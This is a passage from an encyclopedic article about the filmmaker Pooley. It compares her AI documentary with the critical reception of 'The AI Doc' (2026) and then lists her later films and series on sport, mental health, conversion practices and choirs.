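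Similar complaints greeted a much better-known documentary six years later, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Like Pooley, Roher interviewed people with opposing views of AI, but he put himself at the centre, as an anxious man about to become a father. He told the podcast of the technology site Engadget that he made the film "because I was scared shitless" (*The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*). He also interviewed the heads of the leading AI companies, whereas the best-known people in Pooley's film are academics, writers and a Hollywood director. Both films conclude that more discussion is needed. Brian Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, approved of that ending, while TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) called the film an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary"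 in its headline. The harshest criticism came from the linguist Emily Bender, one of Roher's interviewees. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, called the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They objected that Roher let his speakers make false or extravagant claims unchallenged, and that he treated existing products and imaginary future ones as the same thing. They do not discuss Pooley's film.

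### Work since the AI film

Pooley's other feature of 2020, *The Girl on the Bridge*, premiered at the New Zealand International Film Festival within months of the AI film's release. It follows Jazz Thornton, a mental health campaigner who had survived suicide attempts, as she looks for a way to tell the story of a friend who died. Like *The Promise*, it approaches a difficult public issue through one determined person.

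None of the later films and series on her website is about AI. In 2022 she produced *Dame Valerie Adams: More Than Gold*, a feature about the Olympic shot-put champion, and *Beyond Conversion*, a television documentary about New Zealand's ban on practices meant to change people's sexuality or gender identity. She also directed and produced a film for the sports streaming service DAZN, *Joseph Parker – Fightback*, about a heavyweight boxer trying to return to the top. Her four-part series *Choir Games* (2025), a New Zealand-Canada co-production, follows a choir from New York City and another from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, to the World Choir Games.
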